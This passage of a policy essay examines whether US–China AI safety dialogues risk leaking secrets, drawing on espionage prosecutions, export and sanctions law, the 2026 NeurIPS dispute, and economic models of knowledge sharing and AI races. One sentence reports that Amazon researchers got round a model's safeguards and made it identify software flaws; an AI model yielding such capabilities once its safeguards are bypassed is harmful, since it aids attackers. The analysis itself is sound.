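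A safety dialogue, however, lacks much of what made Xu's approach work. Zheng came alone to an event his employer didn't know about, and his hosts paid him and hid who they were. A dialogue usually brings together several people from each country, and a participant's colleagues are likely to know he is there. The greater danger may come afterwards, if someone uses the acquaintance to propose a paid lecture or a consulting job. Guest and colleagues' argument covers what participants would say at the meeting but not these later approaches. Still, a recruiter hardly needs a dialogue to find an engineer, since Chen found Zheng on LinkedIn.

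The same university also hosted a second GE engineer that summer, Xiaoqing Zheng, who worked on seals for steam turbines at GE's power division. The FBI learned of his talk in Nanjing by chance in November 2017, during what the Second Circuit, which heard his appeal, describes as an unrelated investigation. A jury later convicted him of conspiring to commit economic espionage, and he received two years in prison. He argued on appeal that no foreign government had sponsored or coordinated what he did. The court ruled in 2024 that the law does not require proof of such sponsorship or coordination, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ex-GE Engineer’s Economic Espionage Conviction Withstands Appeal* (2024).

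### Telling fellow scientists

The case closest to what people fear from a dialogue is much older and concerns nuclear weapons. In 1985 Peter Lee, a physicist at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, travelled to Beijing at the Chinese government's expense. There he talked and lectured to Chinese scientists in hotel rooms about his work on hohlraums, devices used to simulate nuclear detonations with lasers. Some of what he told them was classified. In May 1997, when he worked for a defence contractor, he returned to China and discussed his research on tracking submarines by satellite radar. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Report on the Investigation of Peter Lee* (2001), he confessed to the FBI that October to giving away classified information on both trips.

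Because the information was classified, prosecutors used the laws on national defence secrets rather than trade secrets. Lee pleaded guilty to passing classified information in 1985 and to lying about his 1997 trip. The judge, Terry Hatter, suspended Lee's prison term because he believed Lee had not acted out of malice. But he also wanted to warn other scientists, saying, "You cannot leave to a scientist the discretion of what should be classified" (Los Angeles Times, 1998).

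How much harm Lee did is disputed. The Los Angeles Times' *Chinese Scientists Defend Southland Spy* reported that a group of Chinese physicists had written in his defence that his lectures in both years dealt purely with basic research, though they had an obvious interest in saying so. Thomas Cook of Los Alamos, the government's technical witness, told a Senate subcommittee that Lee had admitted knowingly passing a document marked secret to associates from China's nuclear weapons academy. *An Earlier China Spy Case Points Up Post-Cold War Ambiguities* quotes Lee's explanation that he had been carried away by "scientific enthusiasm".

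This is a problem for the 2023 argument, whose first step is that researchers who are willing to share an insight can already publish it. Lee was willing to share classified work, but he could not have published it. He could only tell people in private, and the trips to Beijing gave him the chance. An AI engineer whose employer won't let her publish is in a similar position if she sees no harm in telling a colleague. The second step, that unwilling people will stay silent, doesn't apply to her either, because she is willing.

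One physicist's case is limited evidence. Washington and Beijing were on much better terms in 1985 than they are now, so Lee may have felt less need for caution than a researcher would today. His hosts had also invited him alone, whereas at a dialogue he would have had American colleagues in the room, one of whom might have stopped him. But the prospect of prison did not deter him, and it is hard to believe that a general sense of rivalry would be a stronger deterrent.

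### Extraction from a distance

In 2026 the White House accused China of distilling American models on an industrial scale and promised to share intelligence with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, according to The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand*. This was the most prominent American complaint about AI theft that year, and it did not involve insiders or meetings.

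A company can distill a rival's model by opening accounts with the rival's service and training its own model on the answers. The company still doesn't learn how the rival trained the original, so it may fall behind again when the rival releases its next model.

It is doubtful whether distillation counts as stealing a trade secret. A developer sells its model's answers to anyone who pays, and trade secret law expressly permits reverse engineering. The case would be stronger against a company that used deception, such as opening accounts under false names or getting round a block on its country. Either way, the more a company can learn by questioning a rival's model, the less it needs to learn from meeting the rival's engineers. But if a developer keeps its best model for internal use, competitors cannot distil it and have more reason to seek out the people who work on it.

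### What the court record misses

All four prosecutions involve a talk, but its role differs. Ding's talk exposed him. Xu used a speaking invitation to lure David Zheng, whose computer files he wanted most. Xiaoqing Zheng's talk brought him to the FBI's attention. Only Lee is known to have given away secrets mainly by speaking. Four cases are too few to estimate how often secrets leak through conversation, and even a complete list of prosecutions would probably understate it.

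Investigators find leaks that leave traces. Ding left uploads on Google's own servers, and Xu left phones full of messages. An engineer who reveals too much over dinner leaves no such record, and neither she nor the listener has any reason to report it. Lee's case shows how hard it can be to uncover a spoken leak. FBI agents followed him around China in 1997 and tapped his telephones in California, but he could not be convicted until he confessed, 12 years after the lectures in Beijing.

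If investigators detect copied files more often than spoken leaks, the record of known cases could greatly understate how many secrets leave in conversation. Suppose that over a decade 100 secrets leave American companies in copied files and another 100 in conversation. If investigators catch 20 of the copiers but only one of the talkers, the known cases will include 20 file thefts and one spoken leak, although the two were equally common. These detection rates are invented, because nobody knows the real ones.

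Two other factors affect which cases become public. A company that discovers a theft may prefer to dismiss the employee quietly, since a trial would expose its poor security and might reveal more of the secret. Prosecutors also choose where to look. American investigators have paid particular attention to scientists with ties to China, most visibly in the China Initiative, a Justice Department programme that ended in 2022 after several of its cases against academics collapsed. This attention turns up more cases involving China than an even-handed search would, and it produces accusations that don't hold up.

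An accusation can also circulate for a long time before anyone tests it. *China rejects ‘baseless’ claims it spied on Nvidia boss*, in Hürriyet Daily News, reported that Nvidia's board opened an inquiry in November 2026 into press reports that Chinese intelligence had targeted the company's chief executive, Jensen Huang. The board said it had no reason to think any secrets were compromised, and Beijing called the claims baseless.

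### The same fear in China

Chinese researchers hear similar warnings about foreigners. The Ministry of State Security, Xu's former employer, has publicly cautioned that foreign spies use academic exchanges to approach Chinese experts. Western intelligence agencies don't publish their methods, so outsiders can't easily judge how often this happens, but it is plausible. James Olson, a former head of counterintelligence at the CIA, testified for the prosecution at Xu's trial that Xu's treatment of Zheng fitted the step-by-step process spies use to recruit sources, and that every intelligence service uses the same process, including the CIA.

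An honest invitation can look like the first step of that process. An unfamiliar institute writes to a Chinese researcher, praises her work, suggests a topic close to her job and offers to pay for the flight. The organisers of a genuine safety workshop might do the same, and neither she nor her employer can tell from the letter which it is. Caution may keep her from telling a spy anything useful, but it may also lead her to turn down a genuine workshop.

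## Rules that forbid sharing, as distinct from choosing silence

A Chinese researcher may stay away from a workshop because she suspects a spy will be there, because her institute refused permission, or because an official told her not to travel. Only the first is her own decision, but the organisers see only that she didn't come. Similarly, a participant who won't answer a question may be obeying the law, keeping a promise to his employer or following his own judgement.

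The 2023 argument relies mainly on his own judgement. Self-restraint only stops people who agree they should hold back, while law and contract also apply to those who disagree. An engineer who sees no harm in explaining her employer's method will stay quiet only if a rule forbids it, and she may still break the rule, as Peter Lee did when he lectured on classified work in Beijing.

Rivalry between the two countries makes individual researchers more careful, but it also leads governments and employers to write more rules. A researcher who stays silent at a meeting may be following one of those rules, so the silence is weak evidence of self-restraint.

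### Research that American law leaves alone

The United States has long exempted most open science from its controls on technology. The Reagan administration set out this policy in September 1985 in NSDD-189, the *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information*. Under the directive, the results of fundamental research should stay unrestricted as far as possible. An agency that wants to keep the results of federally funded university research secret has to classify them, and it should decide whether to do so before it awards the grant.

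The directive drew on a National Academy of Sciences study from three years earlier, led by Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University. The study found that a good deal of American technology had reached the Soviet Union, but that universities and open scientific communication had contributed little. That supports the idea that scientific meetings spread little sensitive knowledge, but the finding concerned fundamental research, and many of the most valuable AI methods now belong to companies that don't publish them. The directive warned that the problem might grow as government, universities and industry worked more closely together.

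The Commerce Department applies the same principle in its current export regulations, under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *“Technology” or “software” that arises during, or results from, fundamental research*. Research counts as fundamental if its results are of a kind that scientists ordinarily publish and share broadly, and if the researchers have not accepted restrictions for commercial or national security reasons. The export rules don't apply to the results of such research if the researchers intend to publish them.

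A company can do fundamental research too, even if it reviews papers before publication to protect its patent rights, as long as the review delays them only temporarily. But if managers can hold a paper back because it would help a competitor, the researchers are not free to publish. Once the company decides to keep a result to itself, the result can fall under the export rules. If the company later removes all its restrictions, the result qualifies for the exclusion again.

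So two people with the same training trick can have different legal positions. Under American export law, a professor who plans to publish it next year may explain it to a Chinese colleague today, but a company engineer whose employer wants it kept secret can't rely on the exclusion. The professor's case is the exception in Guest and colleagues' footnote.

### Telling someone as a form of export

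If an engineer in California explains controlled technology to a Chinese colleague at the next desk, American law treats this as an export to China, known as a deemed export. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *What is a deemed export?*, the rule exempts releases to American citizens, permanent residents and certain protected people. The exemption therefore covers a Chinese citizen with a green card, but not one on a temporary work visa. Boston College's *Key Definitions*, a guide for university staff, lists oral briefings and site visits as ways to make a deemed export.

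Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, technology can be subject to the export rules without needing a licence. Whether it needs one depends on what the technology is, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it. Technology that is subject to the rules but not on the Commerce Department's control list gets the label EAR99, and exporters can send most of it to most places without a licence.

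### A question in Singapore

Suppose that an engineer from an American AI company attends a safety workshop in Singapore. Over coffee, a researcher from a Chinese university asks how her company trained its latest model to notice its own mistakes. The answer involves a method that the company has not published. To find out whether export law lets her answer, she would have to work through several questions:

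1. Is the method already public? If it were, she could discuss it. The Code of Federal Regulations (2018) also treats material as published once someone has submitted it to the organisers of an open conference with the aim of making it public. Her company has not done this.
2. Does the method come from fundamental research? It doesn't qualify, because the company has decided to keep it secret.
3. Is it technology in the legal sense? The definition covers information needed to develop, produce or use something, so a usable description of a training method could well qualify.
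4. Would answering count as an export? Very probably. The deemed export rule covers conversations inside the United States, but she can also export technology by explaining it abroad. The Code of Federal Regulations (2014) expressly included oral exchanges in either place, and later changes to the wording have not made speech exempt.
5. Does this export need a licence? Probably not, if the method is a general one and the listener works at an ordinary university. The Biden administration wrote a rule controlling the weights of the most advanced models in January 2025, but the Trump administration abandoned it that May. The control list has no entry aimed at general methods for training language models.

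Whether the engineer needs a licence for the last answer could depend on who is listening. The Commerce Department's Entity List names organisations that need a licence to receive American technology, and for many of them the requirement extends to EAR99 items. Beihang University and the Harbin Institute of Technology, two leading Chinese universities, are on the list. The engineer would also need a licence if she knew that her answer would serve Chinese military intelligence.

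In the ordinary case, then, export law probably wouldn't stop her, but her confidentiality agreement would. Such agreements typically forbid employees to reveal the company's unpublished technical information to any outsider, whatever that person's nationality. The agreement doesn't cover what is already public, and it usually can't stop her from using her general skill and experience. Her employer can waive it, for instance by approving a talk in advance, though that approval would not replace an export licence if she needed one.

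Small changes to the conversation lead to different results:

| What happens at the workshop | Export rules | Confidentiality agreement |
|---|---|---|
| She explains a method from her company's published paper | Do not apply | Allows it |
| A professor explains an unpublished method that he intends to publish | Do not apply | He has probably signed none that covers it |
| She explains her company's secret method to someone from an ordinary Chinese university | Probably no licence needed | Forbids it |
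| She explains it to someone from an organisation on the Entity List | May need a licence | Forbids it |
| She mentions what an unreleased model can do, but not how it works | Probably do not apply | Probably forbids it |
| She says that her team tried an idea and gave up | Unclear | Probably forbids it |

The last two rows show that export law may miss much of what people let slip in conversation. The rules cover information only if it meets the legal definition of technology, and a remark about what a model can do probably doesn't. The contract is broader, but an employer can dismiss or sue an engineer who breaks it only if the employer finds out.

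The agreement also complicates the second step of the 2023 argument, which counts commercial secrecy among a researcher's own reasons for silence. The company owns the secret, and its employee may care little about protecting it. She may even think that sharing the method would make everyone's models safer, and stay quiet only because her contract requires it.

### The order against Anthropic's models

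In June 2026 the Commerce Department used its export powers far more broadly. Anthropic had released two models on 9 June: Fable 5, for general use, and Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards, for selected cybersecurity partners. Three days later the department ordered the company to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) confirmed that the order covered the company's own foreign employees.

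Reports that Washington had suspended foreigners' access were correct, but the order affected Americans too. Anthropic explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it shut off both models for everyone because it could not reliably check users' nationalities in real time.

The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, cited the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would get hold of the models, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had got around Fable's safeguards and made it identify software flaws. Anthropic replied that several weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so, but if it was right, the order did little to keep this ability from China.

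The restrictions did not last long. On 26 June Lutnick exempted some trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos. He withdrew the requirement for both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored public access to Fable the next day. Baran (2026) reports in *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that his letter specifically lifted the ban on deemed exports. The department kept the right to reimpose the requirement.

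Lawyers doubted that the department had the power to do this. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three official opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, under which using software over the internet is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues similarly that someone who sends a question to a model never sees its weights or code. The department might answer that users can distil the model, but the export rules don't treat giving a foreigner in the United States a finished program as a deemed export, even though a skilled person can sometimes work out its source code.

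This order concerned the use of a model, not conversations about how Anthropic trained it, but it showed how abruptly the rules on foreign nationals can change. The department can send such an order to a single company, in confidence and without warning, so an engineer at a workshop may not know that her employer received one that morning.

It also showed that law and self-restraint restrict different people. While the order was in force, the licence requirement covered a Chinese citizen at Anthropic however discreet he was, but not an indiscreet American colleague.

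### Secrecy and travel rules in China

Chinese law gives researchers less certainty about what they may say. Its definition of espionage already included passing on state secrets and intelligence. The revised Anti-Espionage Law, in force since July 2023, added illegally providing other documents, data or materials related to "national security and interests". The law does not define these interests, and the government has made AI a national priority, so a researcher can't easily tell whether the results of an unpublished test of a Chinese model are covered.

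China also controls technology exports. The government keeps a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence, and in 2020 it added several AI technologies, including some for recommending content and recognising speech. The controls cover transfers through trade, investment or technical cooperation. A joint research project could fall under them more easily than a remark at a workshop, but a cautious employer may restrict both.

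Travel limits can keep researchers from attending events abroad at all. The Wall Street Journal reported in February 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States, partly for fear they might reveal confidential information about the country's progress. Those who went anyway had to report their plans beforehand and tell officials afterwards whom they had met. The following month, The Information reported that some DeepSeek employees could no longer travel abroad freely and that the company's owner was holding their passports. Both accounts relied on unnamed sources, and neither described a published rule.

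A clearer case followed in 2026, though it involved founders and a business deal. Chinese regulators reportedly barred two executives of Manus, a start-up that makes AI agents, from leaving the country while reviewing the company's sale to Meta, according to The Standard's *China boycotts top AI conference after ban on papers from US-sanctioned entities* (2026). The regulators were examining whether the deal broke rules on investment, technology exports or national security, according to The News International's *China boycotts global AI conference following restrictions from US-sanctioned research entities*. Beijing later blocked the sale, even though Manus had moved its team to Singapore. Other founders may conclude that working abroad doesn't free them from Chinese controls.

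Such limits affect who comes to a meeting as well as what people say there. If officials let only trusted people travel, the Chinese participants at a dialogue may be unusually careful, which would lead Americans who meet them to overestimate how cautious Chinese researchers are in general. A duty to report afterwards also makes it harder for Americans to keep information secret, because a Chinese participant may have to tell an official about a casual remark they would otherwise never have passed on.

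### The NeurIPS submission rule

In March 2026 sanctions law disrupted the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), one of the most open meetings in AI, which draws tens of thousands of researchers each year. In 2025 China overtook the United States in the number of papers presented there, and Tsinghua University replaced Google as the largest contributor, according to an analysis cited in The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026).

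On 23 March the foundation that runs the conference published a handbook for authors with a new condition barring it from providing "services" to people representing sanctioned institutions. Caixin Global's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance, Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026) reports that these services included peer review and publication. The foundation is based in California, so it had to obey American sanctions even though the main conference was in Sydney.

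The handbook linked to a US Treasury search tool that covers several lists with different legal consequences. The strictest list names Specially Designated Nationals, with whom Americans may not do business without permission. Chinese news outlets reported that it included about 873 Chinese entities. The tool also covers companies under narrower restrictions, such as Huawei and SenseTime, whose securities Americans may not buy. That ban doesn't prevent a conference from reviewing papers by the companies' researchers.

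Accounts differ on whether the handbook's text was as broad as the page it linked to. Global Times' *Top AI conference NeurIPS issues apology for following US sanctions policy* (2026) quotes a clause from the original handbook that mentions only SDNs and people affiliated with them. The Star's *China tech groups call for boycott of top AI conference* (2026), an AFP report, says the organisers limited the rule to SDNs later. Either way, a Huawei author who followed the link would have had good reason to think the conference had excluded him.

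The China Computer Federation, a professional society, responded on 25 March by asking Chinese researchers to stop submitting papers to NeurIPS and to refuse to review for it. It also threatened to remove the conference from its list of recommended venues. The Chinese Association of Automation made a similar call the next day.

The China Association for Science and Technology (CAST), the country's largest body for scientists and engineers, went further on 27 March. It stopped accepting applications for funding to attend NeurIPS 2026 and said it would not count papers accepted there as representative work in its own evaluations. It left specialist societies free to judge the papers' academic value. Tang (2026) reports in *China Science Body Condemns NeurIPS Over Alleged Politicization* that CAST had already accused the organisers of bringing "political hegemony" into academic exchange.

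Some researchers elsewhere objected too. Tan Zhi Xuan, a computer scientist in Singapore with no connection to a sanctioned institution, announced that she would not review papers for the conference that year.

NeurIPS (2026) backed down and apologised on 27 March, four days after publishing the handbook. It blamed a miscommunication between the foundation and its lawyers, who had linked to restrictions much broader than the conference had to follow. The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology* (2026) reports that the organisers replaced the link with one to a list of sanctioned people and companies, but kept the statement that they must comply with American law.

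The law's requirements are open to some argument, even for SDNs. Harvard Law Review notes that the main American sanctions statute bars the government from restricting the exchange of "informational materials". In 2004 the Treasury also dropped a requirement that journals get permission to edit papers from embargoed countries. A conference could ask the Treasury for guidance or an exemption. Yasser Roudi of King's College London told The Transmitter that the handbook should have said whether the organisers had tried.

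Despite the apology, CAST was still refusing to count NeurIPS papers in mid-April, weeks before the submission deadline. One Chinese scientist told The Wire China that many of his peers had decided not to submit because they feared that doing so would be seen as politically incorrect and might hurt their careers. CAST had meanwhile approached the organisers of Chinese AI conferences about making those conferences more competitive. It is unclear whether the China Computer Federation withdrew its call for a boycott after NeurIPS corrected the rule.

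Neither CAST nor the federation had made it illegal to submit, and these scientists were not keeping secrets, since they could send the same paper to another conference, where American researchers could read it. They gave up the chance to present it at NeurIPS and talk to the people who came. Their reasons are hard to classify as law, contract or free choice, because a researcher who depends on official recognition may feel he has little choice.

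Some Chinese scientists stayed involved. Yisen Wang of Peking University is still listed as a tutorial chair for the conference, which runs in Sydney from 6 to 12 December, with smaller meetings in Atlanta and Paris. A fall in Chinese attendance would be hard to interpret, because authors may stay away in protest, for lack of money or because they can't get permission to travel.

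## When rivals gain by talking and when they gain by silence

An employer will rarely find out what an engineer says over coffee, so her confidentiality agreement may not keep her quiet. Whether she talks depends largely on what she stands to gain or lose. The 2023 argument depends on the assumption that rivalry pushes her towards silence. Economists who have studied the same situation among competing companies find that rivals often have good selfish reasons to talk.

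### A conversation as a series of trades

In 2008 the economist Jeremy Stein published a model of conversation between competitors. He wanted to explain, among other things, why fund managers in the same city tend to make similar trades. They seem to be swapping investment ideas, even though each wants to beat the others.

The model has two players, A and B, who take turns:

1. A starts with an idea, which she can share with B or keep to herself.
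2. If she shares it, B has a probability p of thinking of a further idea that builds on hers. If she doesn't, he has no chance of thinking of it.
3. If B has a further idea, he faces the same choice, and A has the same probability p of improving on what he tells her.
4. The conversation ends when one of them runs out of ideas or decides to keep one back.

Each idea makes the same product cheaper to manufacture, but is worth only β times as much as the one before it, where β is between 0 and 1. A share θ of each player's customers could buy from either player. A player makes money from these contested customers only if her costs are lower than her rival's, but she keeps the full saving on her other customers.

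So if A stays silent, she is one idea ahead in the contested part of the market. If she talks, she gives up that lead but may get an improvement back, and later perhaps an improvement on her own reply. Stein shows that both players will keep sharing honestly if

pβ ≥ θ

For a rival to gain by talking, the chance of a reply multiplied by the reply's value relative to the idea given away has to be at least as large as the contested share of the market.

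Suppose p is 0.5 and β is 0.9, so pβ is 0.45 and the first idea cuts costs by 10%. The product's original cost is 1, which is also the most customers will pay. If A keeps the idea to herself, she earns 0.10 per customer from her whole market, because B can't match her costs. If she shares it and they keep talking until one of them runs out of ideas, she can expect a saving of about 18%, but she will earn it only from the customers she doesn't share with B.

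| Contested share of customers (θ) | A's expected profit if silent | A's expected profit if she talks | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.100 | 0.145 | Talk |
| 0.6 | 0.100 | 0.073 | Stay silent |

The condition for sharing an idea is the same at every point in the conversation. Later ideas are worth less, but this reduces the benefit of withholding one as much as it reduces the benefit of continuing to talk.

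The result depends heavily on the assumption that B can't reach the next idea without A's. If B could, A would lose nothing by keeping quiet, or even by giving B a false idea, since B would discover the lie only after going home and trying it. Stein proves that honest conversation is impossible in that case, however long the two might talk. When B needs A's idea, lying is no better than silence, because a misled B has nothing useful to send back.

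The model represents rivalry with θ. Stein's result supports Guest and colleagues on this point, since it shows that fiercer competition can prevent a conversation. But competitors will still talk if each expects enough in return. That is most likely when both are experts working on the same hard problem, and the organisers of a technical safety meeting try to bring such people together. If a Chinese participant's institute has told him to reveal nothing, his American counterpart can't expect a useful reply and so has less reason to tell him anything.

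### Why rough ideas travel further

Stein then puts more players in a line, where each competes with his immediate neighbours. After A and B finish talking, B can start a conversation with C, who can go on to talk to D.

B has less reason to start this second conversation than A had to start the first. A gave away one idea in the hope of getting one back. B would have to give C the refined version, which contains everything he and A worked out, so the better the first conversation went, the more he would give away. In return, he too can hope for only one further idea at a time.

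In Stein's example, θ is 0.1, β is 0.95 and p is 0.5. B talks to C only if his conversation with A produced six ideas or fewer. On average, the first conversation produces two ideas and six more conversations follow. If the players are more talented, so that p is 0.8, the first conversation produces five ideas on average, but only 4.25 more conversations follow. Ideas that travel far therefore tend to be rough, and Stein compares the furthest-travelling ones to gossip. Well-developed ideas stay with the few people who developed them.

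If this model held for AI, it would be fairly reassuring about meetings. A hunch about why training runs become unstable might pass through half a dozen laboratories, but a tested fix would stay in one or two. One reason to be less reassured is that ideas in the model become valuable only through many rounds of refinement, so a rough idea is never worth much. In AI, a single sentence about what works can be worth a great deal, as OpenAI's disclosures about o1 may have been.

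Stein's players also stop talking because the next person in the line is a competitor. But a researcher who brings a good idea back from a meeting can tell all her colleagues, since they are on the same side. The "small group" that keeps the idea may therefore be an entire company. Some Chinese developers, such as DeepSeek, also publish much of what they learn.

### Engineers in rival steel mills

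The best-known evidence that competitors share secrets comes from steelmaking. In *Cooperation Between Rivals*, Eric von Hippel (1988) describes a study he first published in 1987 of American minimills, which make steel by melting scrap in electric furnaces instead of starting from ore. He chose the four largest of about 40 such companies, plus six others at random, and interviewed their managers, mostly by telephone. He later added an eleventh, Quanex, because people at other companies told him it behaved differently.

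Managers at all ten of the original companies reported that their staff routinely traded proprietary know-how, sometimes with direct competitors. Typically, an engineer with a problem would call someone he had met at a conference who worked for another mill. The other engineer would help if the answer wasn't vital to his own company and the caller knew his business and was likely to be useful to him later. Some mills even trained a competitor's workers for free, or sent their own people to help set up unfamiliar equipment.

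Nobody kept count of these favours, but people who received help felt strongly obliged to return it. A manager at Chaparral, one of the largest producers, said his company wouldn't let a competitor into its plant unless the competitor did the same. Quanex didn't trade at all. It thought it had nothing to learn from the minimills and saw itself as a maker of specialty steel, a business where it said secrecy was normal. Von Hippel could not check what the managers told him about trading, but the ten accounts were detailed and similar.

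He explains the pattern by splitting the value of a piece of know-how into two parts. R is what it earns a company that has shared it with a competitor. ΔR is the extra that the company would earn by keeping it exclusive. Suppose that two mills each have one trick that the other lacks, and that the two tricks are equally valuable. If they trade, each ends up with 2R. If both keep quiet, each has R + ΔR. Trading is better for both when R is larger than ΔR:

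- If R is 10 and ΔR is 4, each mill earns 20 by trading and 14 by keeping quiet.
- If R is 10 and ΔR is 15, each earns 20 by trading and 25 by keeping quiet.

Even in the first case, a mill that takes the other's trick without sharing its own earns 24. Trading therefore works best between people who expect to need each other again, because someone who cheats loses future help. Stein's players don't need a continuing relationship, because the reward for talking comes within the same conversation.

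Von Hippel argues that ΔR is usually small. A competent engineer could work out most of his competitors' know-how, given some time and money, and his company could usually get by without it. But the value of secrecy can change quickly. Aerospace engineers told him and his students that they exchanged most know-how freely until a competition for an important government contract approached. Then they stopped sharing anything that might affect who won, and after the award they started again. A competitor who needed the know-how before the deadline would not have had time to rediscover it.

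AI developers might behave similarly. A training trick that any good laboratory would find within two months is worth little as a secret, unless rival companies both plan to release a model next month. If developers came to believe that the first to build a certain system would gain a lasting advantage, they would have reason to guard even minor tricks, and they would be most careful with the most important knowledge.

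The need to return favours also makes this sort of trading harder between Americans and Chinese. An engineer in San Francisco who helps someone at a neighbouring company can call him next month with a question. She can't count on the same from a researcher in Beijing, who may need permission to talk to her. Von Hippel gives a different reason why American or Japanese chip makers, for example, might trade know-how at home but not with foreigners. A group of companies that cuts its prices may gain proportionally more sales than the whole industry would by doing the same, so the group may profit more from ideas that lower costs.

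Anyone who wants to trade information also needs something to offer. Before he studied the sapphire measurements, Harry Collins found that laser laboratories preferred to help those that could give something back, even though the laboratories were not commercial companies. By that standard, a leading American laboratory has little reason to trade with a Chinese one that is far behind. It has more reason to trade with one that has nearly caught up, but that is also the competitor it would most want to beat.

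One of the minimills had found a way to roll a particular steel shape that no other minimill could make, which brought in an extra $140 a ton. By comparison, a ton of ordinary wire rod cost an American minimill about $284 to make in 1981. The company was generally open with competitors, but it kept this method to itself for several years. Then its production staff apparently explained it to a competitor at a meeting of the Bar Mill Association, and the sales department was furious.

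The engineers could presumably have told the same competitor the secret by telephone at any time in those years, but it got out at the meeting. This is a small counterexample to the claim that meetings add little because people who are willing to share can do so without them.

### Whether a state should want its rival to know

Governments also have to consider what might unintentionally be revealed about their country's capabilities. Besides its military effects, a rival's knowledge of a country's progress may change how many safety precautions both sides take, and therefore the risk of an accident that harms everyone.

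*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a randomly drawn capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety level wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the team's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. How much the teams cut corners on safety depends partly on their enmity. At an enmity of 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster, and at 0 it doesn't mind who wins.

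The table applies their formulas to two teams, where capability can vary by twice as much as the safety level can.

| What each team knows | Chance of disaster at enmity 1 | Chance of disaster at enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 19% |
| Both teams' capabilities | 42% | 23% |

A team that knows only its own capability cuts corners if it is weak, but a weak team rarely wins. When the teams know each other's capabilities, the risk depends on the gap between them. A leader who is far ahead can take full precautions and still win. If the other team is close behind, the leader has to drop precautions until the follower no longer thinks even greater risks are worth taking.

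Real developers know a fair amount about their own systems, so leaks at a dialogue would move them from the second row towards the third. At full enmity, this raises the chance of disaster from 33% to 42%. But if the meeting also halved the enmity, the chance would fall to 23%. Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity by building trust between nations and sharing discoveries, and they warn that secrecy can hinder trust. There is also an exception to their result about information, since knowing a rival's capability can make the race safer if enmity is low and capability matters little compared with risk-taking. With an enmity of 0.5 and capability varying by only half as much as safety can, the chance of disaster falls from 78% to 67%.

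Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, find that two states may compete less if they learn that their capabilities are far apart, but that each has a reason to take more risks if they learn that they are close. As Guest and Williams noted, disclosure adds danger only if the race is decisive, meaning that a small lead in performance greatly raises the chance of winning.

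This is why the two models differ. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the race is as decisive as possible because the highest score always wins. Suppose two teams are level and one cuts its precautions slightly. Its chance of winning jumps from 50% to 100% in their model, but in a less decisive race it might rise only to 52%, which may not be worth the extra risk of a disaster. Learning that the other side is level then gives a team much less reason to cut precautions.

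Nobody knows how decisive the competition in AI will be. DeepSeek roughly matched o1 on several tests within 130 days, which suggests that a small lead doesn't last long or decide much. But if AI systems take over most AI research, a developer with a slightly better system might improve it faster and widen its lead. People who expect this have more reason to worry about what a rival learns.

News of a rival's progress may also affect a leader and a laggard differently. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that competitors develop AI less safely when they fall behind, so telling a competitor that it is behind may be dangerous. In the model in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by contrast, a laggard that is weak or only moderately hostile doesn't use a risky technology until it has caught up. For such a laggard, learning how to build the technology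 could matter more than learning who is ahead.

A clear lead can also be dangerous. According to *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), a front-runner that is sure of winning may race, whereas neither side can be sure of winning when the technology is uncertain. The paper's model lets governments only pause completely or race with a 15% risk of catastrophe, so it is little help in judging smaller changes in caution.

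Secrecy can be dangerous when competitors would rather stop. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) considers companies whose risk of disaster is high relative to their profits, and each of which would stop if and only if the others did. When they can't monitor each other well, they end up in a war of attrition, each holding out for the others to stop. More information would help in this case, though a participant's remark at a dinner would be a poor substitute for reliable monitoring.

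Developers sometimes want their competitors to know how well they are doing. *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure* (2016) lists several motives for this from earlier research, including signaling strength and persuading cautious competitors to drop out. A company with such a motive might be glad for its staff to hint at an impressive unreleased model, while its government would prefer them to say nothing.

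### The speaker, the employer and the state

Most of these models treat a company or a country as a single player who bears all the gains and losses. But the person at a meeting who decides whether to answer a question bears very few of them. When the minimill's production staff explained their method, the loss of $140 a ton fell on their employer, not on them.

Suppose an engineer owns one hundred-thousandth of her company, and explaining a method to a competitor would cost the company $100 million. Her share of the loss is $1,000. If the conversation helps her solve a problem that has held her up for weeks, or impresses someone who might later offer her a better job, she may well gain more than she loses. Any damage to her country's lead in AI hardly affects her.

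Under Stein's condition, silence can be rational for a government even when the engineer and her employer would both gain from talking. Suppose again that pβ is 0.45. For the engineer, θ may be close to 0, because she loses almost nothing when a Chinese researcher learns something. Her employer may face a θ of about 0.2. OpenAI and Anthropic don't offer their models in China, but they compete with Chinese developers for customers in other countries. Both values are below 0.45, so the engineer and her employer would gain from the conversation. A government that cares only about its lead has a θ of 1. Since pβ is always less than 1, such a government would never want the conversation, however much both sides learned. These values are made up, and a real government also cares about its companies' profits and about safety.

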